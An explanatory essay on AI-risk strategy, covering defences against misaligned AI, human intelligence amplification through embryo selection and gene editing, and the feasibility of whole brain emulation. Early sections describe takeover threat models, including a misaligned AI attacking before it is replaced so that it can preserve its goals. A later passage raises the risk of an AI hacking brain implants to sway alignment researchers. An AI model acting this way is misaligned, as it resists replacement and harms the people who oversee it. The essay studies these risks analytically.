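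Buterin's side can reply that AIs working for people could also invent defences that nobody has foreseen. That would help most if the defenders' AI was nearly as capable as the attacker's. If it was far behind, it might not understand the attack in time. An unknown method of attack could be faster than all the known ones, so good defences against every known threat would not show that people were safe from a superintelligence.

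### Weaker AIs

People may first have to deal with AIs that are dangerous but not vastly superhuman. Such an AI might, for example, be better at hacking than any human but poor at long-term planning. It would have fewer routes to power than a superintelligence, especially if it had no robots of its own, and would be less likely to think of a route that no human had considered.

A misaligned AI might attack even if it expected to fail. An AI company may replace a model within months, and the new model may have different goals. If the AI expected this, it could decide that a 10 percent chance of taking over now was better than no chance later. Buterin's deterrence wouldn't work on it because it would have little to lose, so the defences would have to stop the attack itself.

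Partial defences could be most valuable in this case. If ten such AIs each tried once, with an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65 percent. If better security and protection against disease cut each one's chance to 2 percent, the overall chance would fall to 18 percent. A failed attack could also give governments evidence that they needed to slow AI down or spend more on defence.

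Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting work on superintelligence, doubts that defences will keep up just because AI improves gradually. He notes that even after COVID-19, governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences before the next disaster. He also asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions caused by chatbots before such delusions appeared.

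Kokotajlo doesn't think protection alone can be enough. He points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks the world might be able to tolerate some weaker misaligned AIs, but only if the most powerful ones are aligned.

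## Would more intelligent people reduce the risk or raise it?

If defences alone can't hold against a misaligned superintelligence, somebody has to work out how to align one. Yudkowsky thinks that problem is too hard for the people now working on it. He proposes halting AI development and using the time to produce people intelligent enough to solve it.

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) means any method of making living or future people much more intelligent. The blogger tsvibt, who works on HIA and expects to continue, explains in *HIA and X-risk part 1* why it might lower the risk from AGI. The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists every reason tsvibt could think of why it might raise that risk.

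The sequel discusses gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. The average IQ is 100, and about two thirds of people score within 15 points of it. IQ tests don't measure many things, including wisdom and creativity, but they are quick and fairly reliable, and a trait is hard to raise if nobody can measure it.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy a weak form of genetic selection for intelligence. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, often producing more embryos than they need. A company can read each embryo's DNA and predict a trait by adding up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) describes Nucleus Genomics, an American company that predicts intelligence and height and screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

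Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how much parents could gain by picking the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. The formula is

expected gain = E(n) × σ.

Here n is the number of embryos, and σ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos from the same parents. E(n) is the expected number of standard deviations above average for the best of n random draws from a bell curve. E(10) is 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom used a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so the best of ten would gain about 11.5 points over an average embryo.

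The spread depends on how good the predictor is. A useless predictor would give every embryo the same score, so σ would be zero and parents would gain nothing by choosing. If a predictor captures a share R² of all the variation in IQ, then roughly

σ = 15 × √(R²/2).

The 2 is there because only about half of a population's genetic variation occurs between siblings. A spread of 7.5 points requires a predictor that captures half of the variation in IQ, and no company has one. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the model Nucleus presented in September 2026 captured about 19 percent, which gives a spread of 4.6 points.

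Nucleus calculates a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos. Without the test, parents would on average get an average embryo, so choosing the best one gains them half of that gap, or about 7.2 points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so dividing the gain by 1.54 gives a standard deviation of 4.65 points in the embryos' predicted IQs.

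| Embryos | E(n) | Gain with a spread of 7.5 | Gain with a spread of 4.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.1 |

Other estimates for existing methods are similar. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most about 9 points, using evidence from 2016 and 2017 that common genetic variants explain at least a third of the variation in test scores. *How to Make Superbabies* credits an earlier company, Heliospect, with 3 to 7 points.

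Even 7 points may be an overestimate. Nucleus got its figure from a model, and nobody has measured the IQs of children whose parents chose them this way. If the best embryo fails to implant, the parents must use the second best, whose expected gain is only about 4.7 points. Nucleus tested its model on siblings of European ancestry, and genetic scores usually predict less accurately for people of other ancestries.

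Testing on siblings matters because a predictor can look accurate for the wrong reasons. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies picked up genes that were common in well-off ethnic groups or families, whose children did well for social reasons. Such genes might help to predict which of two strangers has the higher IQ, but they don't help in choosing between two embryos that would grow up in the same home.

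The tests that researchers use to build these predictors are noisy too, and correcting for the noise raises a predictor's estimated accuracy. Suppose a genetic score correlates at 0.36 with siblings' results on a short intelligence test with a reliability of 0.61. Dividing 0.36 by the square root of 0.61 gives an estimated correlation of 0.46 with the underlying ability. That raises the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos from 5.9 points to 7.5. The correction is reasonable if genes affect the ability and not the noise, but parents should know whether a company has made it.

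They may have trouble finding out. According to Live Science (2026), little compels these companies to be open about the studies behind their services, and scientists have not agreed on how accurate a predictor must be before anyone uses it to choose embryos. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the US advertising industry's watchdog found Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts IQ, height, eye colour and disease. Nucleus said it would appeal. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses much the same mathematics as Shulman and Bostrom and concludes that selecting for continuous traits, such as height or intelligence, is of limited use.

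Even a small gain in the average greatly increases the number of exceptional people. The table below assumes that the children would otherwise have had an average IQ of 100 and that scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes, which is doubtful above 160.

| Average gain | Share with an IQ above 145 | Share with an IQ above 160 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 741 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 7 points | 1 in 177 | 1 in 4,900 |
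| 30 points | 1 in 6 | 1 in 44 |

If 100,000 children a year were born with a gain of 7 IQ points, about 565 of them would have an IQ above 145, compared with 135 otherwise. Commenters on the sequel estimated that between one million and eleven million such people are already alive, so an extra 430 a year would hardly change what humanity can do. A gain of 30 points would produce about 15,700 extra people a year above 145, and hundreds of times the usual number above 160.

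Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. People who want to use HIA to reduce AI risk need something much stronger.

### Stronger methods before birth

A woman usually produces only a few usable eggs in each round of IVF. Biologists hope to grow human eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells, such as skin or blood, as they have done in mice. This is called in vitro gametogenesis (IVG). SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that people in the industry want IVG because it would give parents many more embryos to choose from.

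Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only doubles the gain in intelligence, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

Repeating the selection would do more. Scientists would choose the best embryo, take stem cells from it, grow those into eggs or sperm, and combine them with eggs or sperm from another chosen embryo. They could do this several times before anyone was born. Each round uses up some of the variation, so later rounds would add less than the 7.2 points gained in the first, and five rounds would add less than 36 points. The embryos would also have to come from several families to avoid inbreeding, so the final child would be only a distant relative of each original parent. That would limit demand, because most couples want a child of their own.

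Selecting chromosomes would avoid that problem. Each parent has 22 pairs of ordinary chromosomes and passes on a mixture of each pair, roughly at random. If scientists could put the better chromosome from every pair into an egg and a sperm, they would make 44 favourable choices at once. If all 44 matter equally, the gain would be about √44, or 6.6, times the spread among siblings. With a spread of 4.65 points, the gain would be about 31 points, using the same two parents and today's predictor.

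Nobody knows whether genetic predictions of intelligence would still hold for a child with nearly all the favourable variants. Researchers built the predictors using data from ordinary people, hardly any of whom have that many, and the variants' effects might not add up.

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports that scientists have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Editing at that stage is attractive because every later cell inherits the change. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that wants to show the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks.

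Repairing one faulty gene is much easier than raising intelligence, which depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If an average edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 30 points would take 150 edits. If each edit had a 99 percent chance of going right, all 150 would go right only about 22 percent of the time. Gene editing also requires knowing exactly which variant causes an effect, while embryo selection doesn't, because DNA is inherited in long stretches and an embryo with the neighbouring variants usually has the helpful one too.

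### Drugs and brain implants

Raising the intelligence of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Stimulants can help people stay awake and concentrate, but nobody has found a drug that raises a healthy adult's IQ by anything close to 30 points. Other proposals include editing genes in brain cells and transplanting new cells into the brain, but it isn't clear how either would produce a large gain.

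Brain implants get the most attention. They already let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech by thinking. They have up to a few thousand electrodes, while the brain has about 86 billion neurons. Each tenfold increase in electrodes could take years of research, and three such increases would only bring the number into the millions. Engineers would also have to discover what signals to send to improve a person's reasoning, which is much harder than reading an intention to move a hand.

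If brain implants did work, they would bring a danger that genetic enhancement doesn't, because they depend on software that somebody has to write. A person who thinks with the help of an AI company's system is badly placed to judge whether that company's AI is safe. A misaligned AI that broke into the implants could also influence the people meant to solve alignment.

Advocates of reprogenetics give several reasons for doubting that adult methods would be faster.

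Their strongest argument is that genetic research has more data to work with than research on brain treatments. Billions of people with different genes are already alive, so researchers can compare genes with intelligence without creating new people. Somebody who invents a brain treatment has to try it on a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for a single result. That result is hard to interpret because volunteers get better at intelligence tests with practice. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but are little help in finding out whether it would improve human reasoning.

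The adult brain is also harder to change. It has lost many of the connections it had in childhood, and others have become fixed. The skull and the blood-brain barrier keep treatments out, whereas an embryo begins as one cell that scientists can work on directly. Even a successful treatment might take years to show its full effect, because the person would have to learn new ways of thinking.

Finally, reprogenetics already has customers and draws on several active fields of research. Parents want to avoid disease in their children, and the technology for that is nearly the same as for raising intelligence. Adult methods have a much smaller market and would need a long series of slow experiments. The advocates accept that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could change this, and one of them would probably join it.

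The argument about data convincingly explains why adult methods have made no progress so far, but it is weaker as a forecast. AI could find a promising drug or produce a much better model of the brain. Once a treatment for adults worked, it would start to help within months, while a child conceived on the same day would need decades to do so.

### When would the children be ready?

In a comment on the sequel, a supporter of reprogenetics estimates that about $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly make a strong method technically possible in five to ten years, using IVG together with chromosome selection or repeated editing or selection. If that work started in 2027, the first children could be born between 2033 and 2038 and, after 15 to 20 years of growing up, start contributing between about 2048 and 2058. A few prodigies might contribute earlier, but they would still have to learn the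 field.

Another commenter guesses that HIA will take about 50 years, because scientists would want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before anyone allowed larger changes. The commenter calls this a wild guess, but such caution is normal in medicine, and the faster estimate leaves no time for it.

Both dates are far later than the forecasts of AGI in 2027 or soon after. Even the AI Futures Project's proposed delay of superintelligence to 2040 would end before the first of these children reached adulthood. Like the other slow technologies, this one would be useful only if progress toward AGI stalls or governments hold it back for decades.

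Public opinion may be less of an obstacle to screening embryos for intelligence than most people assume. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which 61 percent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. People preferred screening for disease when asked in general terms, but when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

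Doctors are more cautious. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that scoring embryos on many genes was not ready for clinical use, and that selecting for intelligence was outside the scope of reproductive medicine, according to Radar Digital. Gene editing would face much stronger opposition. Unlike an adult trying a drug, a child can't consent to edited genes or later give them up, and may pass them on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a court later sent him to prison. Another early disaster could set the field back by many years.

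The cost matters too. Some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford (D'Agostino 2026, *Optimized Offspring*). If that continued, many voters would have good reason to oppose the technology, and a few thousand children of rich parents would be too few to change the outlook for AI. Cheap eggs from IVG might eventually make the process less expensive than IVF is now.

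### Why it might lower the risk

One of tsvibt's arguments uses the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose a bias towards the status quo. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction, then either making them more intelligent would, or people happen to have exactly the safest amount of intelligence today. The second possibility would be a strange coincidence, so more intelligence probably reduces the risk.

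The first step is the weak one, because a slightly less intelligent humanity might not have invented nuclear weapons or computers yet, in which case it would be in no danger from AI this century. The sequel gives another answer, that the present level of intelligence could be special because laws and customs have adapted to it, so a sudden change in either direction might do harm. The reversal test is a good reply to somebody who opposes HIA out of habit, but it can't settle whether a more intelligent society would build AGI before learning to control it.

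A better argument is that safety needs difficult ideas more than destruction does. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, an AI that causes havoc is easier to build than one that reliably does good. People trying to build AGI can also learn from a system that doesn't work and try again. tsvibt thinks people trying to align it may get only one attempt, so they have to understand the problem in advance.

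On this view, alignment is short of ideas, and more money or more researchers of the present kind won't supply them, so extra intelligence would help alignment most. That is true only if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes. If ordinary researchers can make steady progress by experimenting on weaker AIs, they don't need to wait for geniuses who would start work around 2050.

More intelligent people might also weaken the motive to build AGI. Supporters of AGI say it would cure cancer, slow ageing and make everyone richer. If millions of brilliant people were already doing those things, fewer people would want to risk building AGI. A credible plan might have some of this effect before the children grew up, because campaigners against AGI could answer "AI will cure cancer" with another way to do it.

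Critics reply that companies build AGI because they can and because they expect it to be cheaper than people, available sooner and able to work around the clock. Advocates of HIA don't expect the effect to be very large either. It would matter most in a debate over a worldwide ban, because governments would have to tell voters what they were giving up.

Finally, more intelligent people might see the danger more clearly. Somebody who is used to exponential growth can be frightened of an epidemic after the first thousand cases, when most people see only a small number. tsvibt gives the example of a needle that has just been in the arm of a person with HIV. People can't see the virus, but they understand it well enough to pull away. AI researchers who understood AGI that well might refuse to build it. If many plainly more capable people all warned against AGI, the remaining researchers would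 also find it harder to dismiss the fear as ignorance.

This might also happen in society as a whole. If HIA were available to everyone, the majority who don't want anyone to take the risk would be better able to restrain the minority who do.

### Why it might raise the risk

*HIA and X-risk part 2* divides research on making AI more capable into two broad types, "Red" and "Blue". Red research scales up proven ideas in huge data centres. Blue research looks for new ideas and may need only an ordinary computer. Extra intelligence would speed up Blue research more because it depends more on difficult ideas. Blue research also appeals to clever people who like puzzles and prefer to work alone.

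This combination is unfortunate because Blue research is also the harder of the two to regulate. Better algorithms already weaken limits on computing power every year, and more intelligent people could make a treaty obsolete without breaking it.

Red research needs fewer brilliant ideas but has far more money. It already attracts talented people despite many public warnings about AI, and there is no obvious reason why children born through HIA would respond differently to the salaries as adults. AI companies might also recruit them deliberately, or hurry to finish AGI before a more intelligent generation could replace or stop them.

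Suppose, to use invented numbers, that for every brilliant person who works on alignment, 20 work on making AI more capable. If HIA doubled the number of brilliant people and they chose their work in the same proportions, it would add 20 people to capabilities work for each one it added to alignment. HIA would then lower the risk only if one alignment researcher reduced it by more than 20 capabilities researchers raised it.

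Regulation would gain least. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger of AI, but explaining it to millions of people takes a lot of work. Politicians need time to understand the problem, deal with other business and negotiate with each other. Most of those politicians are already alive, so a method applied before birth wouldn't help them. AI research could therefore move further ahead of the people trying to control it. A bitter argument over HIA would also use up the attention and goodwill that countries need for a treaty on AI.

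The sequel also argues that alignment would probably benefit less from extra intelligence than research that makes AI more capable. Capabilities researchers can test many ideas at once, see quickly which ones work and combine them. In alignment, a discovery is often a reason why some approach can't succeed, and researchers have to understand the earlier discoveries before they can make the next one. A thousand fairly clever people would speed up capabilities research a great deal, but alignment may need a few extraordinary people. This is another reason to think that today's embryo selection, which adds about 7 IQ points, would do little good.

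Speeding up alignment and AGI research equally might not be enough to solve alignment before AGI arrives. Suppose alignment would take another 30 years at the present pace and AGI would take 20. If more intelligent researchers double both speeds, alignment takes 15 years and AGI takes ten, so AGI still comes first. Alignment research would have to speed up more than one and a half times as much as AGI research to finish first.

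If governments could ban AGI until alignment was ready, HIA would make the ban more useful by shortening the time it had to last. Doubling the speed of alignment research would cut the wait from 30 years to 15. Without a ban, HIA might only bring forward the dates when AGI arrives and alignment is ready.

The long lead time weakens some of these objections. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, the children will be too young to speed it up or stop it. They matter only if AGI still doesn't exist around 2050, and a likely reason for that would be government restrictions. Under those, AI companies could not offer today's salaries, so the worry about money would be weaker. The worry about Blue research would remain, and could be worse. A ban that had lasted 25 years could fail because a few brilliant people found a way to build AGI on computers that nobody thought worth inspecting.

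tsvibt has a general reply to objections like these. If society now sends its cleverest people to work on dangerous technology, that is a serious problem in its own right, and solving it will take intelligence too. This is fair as far as it goes. But the people who might fix society's incentives and the people who might build AGI would grow up at the same time, and the second group already has employers waiting.

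### Does intelligence bring judgement?

The sequel gives the example of a three-year-old who suddenly gets an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous, though not much would go wrong if the child also got an adult's self-control. Raising IQ might have a similar effect on humanity by giving people more power over technology without more wisdom about using it.

One commenter argues that good strategic judgement seems to have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Assuming their own IQ is 145, the commenter starts from an estimate that about 11 million people are more intelligent, and observes that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago, one could have said that these people had never thought about it, but the commenter thinks that is no longer a good explanation. If so, HIA would not supply what humanity most lacks, and could create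 more and harder strategic problems.

The estimate of 11 million is probably too high, because it assumes that the whole world has the same average as the rich countries where psychologists set the scale. The commenter later revised it downwards, but even one million would be enough for the argument.

A more serious problem is that whether someone works on AI risk is a poor test of their judgement. Some very intelligent people have thought about the risk and consider it small. Others care more about another problem, or believe they have no useful skills. Many are busy with jobs and families. The commenter's evidence does still show that intelligence doesn't reliably lead people to act on this danger, and that weakens the hope that cleverer AI researchers would see it and stop.

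The sequel answers that strategic judgement probably requires high intelligence together with other, unknown traits that most people don't have. People with those traits would achieve much more with a higher IQ. Others could partly make up for lacking them, though only slowly and with good teaching, as someone with little natural empathy can learn to understand people by working hard at it.

If this is right, the number of people matters as well as the size of the gain. Suppose one person in a thousand has the other traits, regardless of IQ. Today's methods would add 430 people a year with an IQ above 145, which would yield one person with those traits about every two years. A gain of 30 points would add 15,700 a year, including about 16 with those traits. Some of the rest would also go to work in AI.

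Raising wisdom directly would be better, but nobody has a test for it comparable to an IQ test. Without one, researchers can't find the genes involved, if there are any, and parents can't select for them. Upbringing may do more than genetic selection to make children wise. The sequel's author wants the children to grow up in a culture that reasons well and takes the danger seriously, and thinks building such a culture is valuable whether or not HIA succeeds.

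## How soon could a human brain be emulated?

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means making a computer program that copies a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as its owner would. Emulating an adult who is already good at research would avoid waiting for a gifted child to grow up.

Scientists would first have to scan the brain to find out how its neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals, are connected. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses, and a complete map of these connections is called a connectome. Without this map, scientists could at best build a generic brain that had nobody's memories. They would also have to learn the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience, because a connectome alone is like a circuit diagram that doesn't show what any of the components do.

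An emulation has to do more than imitate someone. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could copy the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

### Why scanning destroys the brain

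To see individual synapses, scientists need to resolve details about 15 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An electron microscope can do this easily, but only on very thin slices. Scientists preserve a dead brain with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. People then look for places where the software has split one neuron in two or joined two together. The images show shapes but very little chemistry, so two synapses that work differently can look the same.

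Expansion microscopy makes the tissue bigger instead. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish points less than about 200 nanometres apart. Scientists fill the tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and stretches the tissue to about 20 times its original size in each direction. Points 15 nanometres apart end up 300 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. Scientists can also add fluorescent dyes that show where particular proteins are.

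Nobody could survive either method, and no scanner for living brains has close to the resolution needed. The best functional MRI resolves details of about a tenth of a millimetre, which is nearly 7,000 times too coarse. Some microscopes can resolve details of a thousandth of a millimetre in living tissue, but only to a depth of about one millimetre. A superintelligence might invent a better method, but it would have to get several million gigabytes of data out of a living brain without damaging it.

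### From worms to people

The table shows how far scientists had got by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The neuron counts come from the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, checking under way | about 80% |
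| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete maps of a female brain and a male nervous system | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, less than 0.0001% of the brain | tiny samples from patients |

Even the human cubic millimetre is mostly unchecked. Of the roughly 16,000 neurons that software identified in it, people had fully checked 104.

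Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are also harder to map because they are larger and have more branches. Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that checking a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while checking a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. He calculates that to map a whole brain for about $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

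In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that a mouse connectome could take 17 years and that human checking alone could cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he says the low hundreds of millions. His main reason is that a Google program called PATHFINDER reduces the checking about eightyfold. The nonprofit E11 Bio is also developing protein labels that give each neuron its own combination of colours, so that software can follow it more easily.

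A working model would need recordings from living brains as well as a cheaper map. Zanichelli and colleagues found that models of brains "remain severely data-constrained", and the scarcest data are about what neurons do. A map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long the signal takes or how each neuron behaves electrically (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Scientists need the recordings to work those out.

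The best recordings from mice follow about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second, or 700 times as many. A human brain would take about 17 trillion. Schons doesn't expect anyone to record a whole mammal's brain in this detail in the near term, so scientists would have to predict what each neuron does from its shape, connections and proteins. They hope to learn how by studying fish and flies, where they can measure both structure and activity, but nobody knows whether the method will work in mammals.

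The largest test so far in a mammal used a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, scientists recorded the activity of 76,000 cells while the mouse watched videos, then mapped 523 million connections in the same tissue.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, thinks the main difficulty is no longer just collecting data. It says nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. Sceptics often bring up the worm, whose nervous system scientists mapped 40 years ago and still can't emulate. Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record, because they twist as they crawl and their heads swing too fast for the software to follow. Both explanations could be right, since nobody can check a model of the worm properly without better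 recordings.

### Did anyone upload a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. Its chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*).

Eon's new step was to connect a simulated body to a brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024. The brain model combines a published connectome of a female fly's brain with a simple model of a neuron. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, which gradually leak away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single number, which they found by trial and error and used for all connections. When they stimulated the neurons that taste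 sugar, the model reproduced some of the activity that makes a real fly feed.

Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but his announcement didn't explain what he had measured. He acknowledged that the fly couldn't form long-term memories. Eon also had to guess how the brain controlled the body, because nobody had scanned the nerves connecting the two in that fly.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that most of the behaviour came from the simulated body, which already had routines for walking and grooming that the brain model only switched on. Even random signals to such a body could produce movements that look like a fly's. The glowing neurons in the video came from a separate model of the visual system, which didn't control the body. Eon hadn't shown that activity inside the model matched activity in a living fly, or that the model had any particular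 fly's memories.

These objections seem to show that "upload" is the wrong word. Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". Shiu's earlier result is still encouraging, because it shows that wiring alone can predict some behaviour. But Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what their circuits do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning. A method that works for flies may therefore fail for people.

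A better map of the fly, released in September, covers all 166,000 neurons in a male's central nervous system, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. It includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and body, so modellers have less to guess. People soon used the map to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault looked into these demonstrations and wrote, "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that played the music game Beat Saber, for example, had trained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

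Eon said in March that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Nobody appears to have finished even a mouse connectome since then. In May the Allen Institute, a research organisation, reported that scientists had models of parts of the mouse brain, such as a column of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, about 0.3 percent of the brain. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, when Eon hopes to have emulated a whole one.

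### What a human scan would take

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, roughly 30 million times that of a fly's brain. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome.

The estimates below for a human scan are rough calculations based on the speed of today's instruments, and any of them could be several times too high or too low.

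Twenty electron microscopes would need four or five years to image a mouse brain, so one microscope would need 80 to 100 years. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so imaging it with one microscope would take around 200,000 years. Scanning a human brain would cost roughly $100 billion.

Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper, but only with faster microscopes. In one demonstration, scientists imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace neurons. At that speed, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year and take about 900,000 years to scan a human brain. Other light microscopes are already 56 times as fast, but don't yet capture enough detail. If engineers could combine that speed with the necessary detail, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $2.8 billion to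 $4 billion.

The laboratory would cut the brain into 1.2 million one-millimetre cubes, and each microscope would have to finish a cube about every five days. If a technician took an hour and a half to prepare each cube, the project would need about 1,000 technicians for the year. To look for more proteins than the dyes can show at once, the laboratory would have to image the tissue again, which would add to the cost and the work.

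Storage would be expensive too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. Even if software compressed them a hundredfold, storing them for a year at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month would cost $4.8 billion. Buying the disks would probably be several times cheaper.

Schons gives a much higher figure, about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. He simply multiplies the expected cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000, using current equipment prices. The lower figure for expansion microscopy depends on an instrument that nobody has built.

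A scan could also fail completely. If scientists discovered afterwards that they should have measured another protein, they couldn't scan again, because the first scan would have destroyed the brain. They would want to scan and emulate several mice before they risked a person.

### Learning over hours and days

Neurons change over very different lengths of time. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, and scientists understand this fairly well. Heavy use can strengthen or weaken a synapse for a few seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength take minutes or hours, and the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones over days and weeks.

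Most models leave out the slower changes, so the connections between neurons stay fixed. An emulation like that might behave normally for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't remember a conversation the next day, let alone work on a research problem for a month.

The slower changes are hard to study because scientists would need to look at the same synapses repeatedly over several days. The microscopes that show enough detail destroy the tissue the first time they are used.

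Small errors in the rules could matter a lot. Some sedatives prevent people from forming memories, and antidepressants can change how people respond emotionally, though both leave most of the brain's wiring in place. By contrast, people who lose a large piece of brain to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. An emulation with a perfect map but slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore seem normal at first and then gradually become abnormal.

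To find the rules, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and chemically fix them at different times to see what has changed. By a rough calculation, each measurement would cost $30 to $100, and a million would cost about $100 million. A hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the lower estimate for the scan. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need, or whether neurons in a dish learn in the same way as neurons in a brain.

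They could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse. A powerful computer once took about ten days to simulate ten seconds of activity in one tiny part of a neuron, and the simulation included only one of the chemical pathways involved. At that speed, an hour of activity would take nearly ten years. Better methods might make these simulations far quicker, so this is probably where a superintelligence could help most.

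### How many chips would an emulation need?

A fairly detailed model of a human brain has 170 trillion synapses and updates each one 10,000 times a second. If each update takes 8 arithmetic operations, the model needs

170 trillion × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

An H100 chip can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind this model needs, so the arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 H100s.

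Most of that work is unnecessary, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would need far less arithmetic. Memory would then become the main limit, because the program would still have to store the state of every synapse. With the extra information needed for learning, that comes to about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 40,000 of them. If the program could leave out most of the weakest synapses without changing how the person thinks, 10,000 might be enough, but nobody has tested that on a detailed model of a brain.

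At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation running at human speed would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. This is another rough calculation. Schons independently estimates about 20,000 chips, but he assumes simpler neurons and still expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data.

More chips wouldn't make an emulation much faster. Each step represents a ten-thousandth of a second, and all the chips have to finish it before any of them can begin the next. At five times normal speed, they would have 20 microseconds for each step, and the calculations for the neurons themselves would take about 11 of those. At ten times normal speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for those calculations even before the chips exchange any signals.

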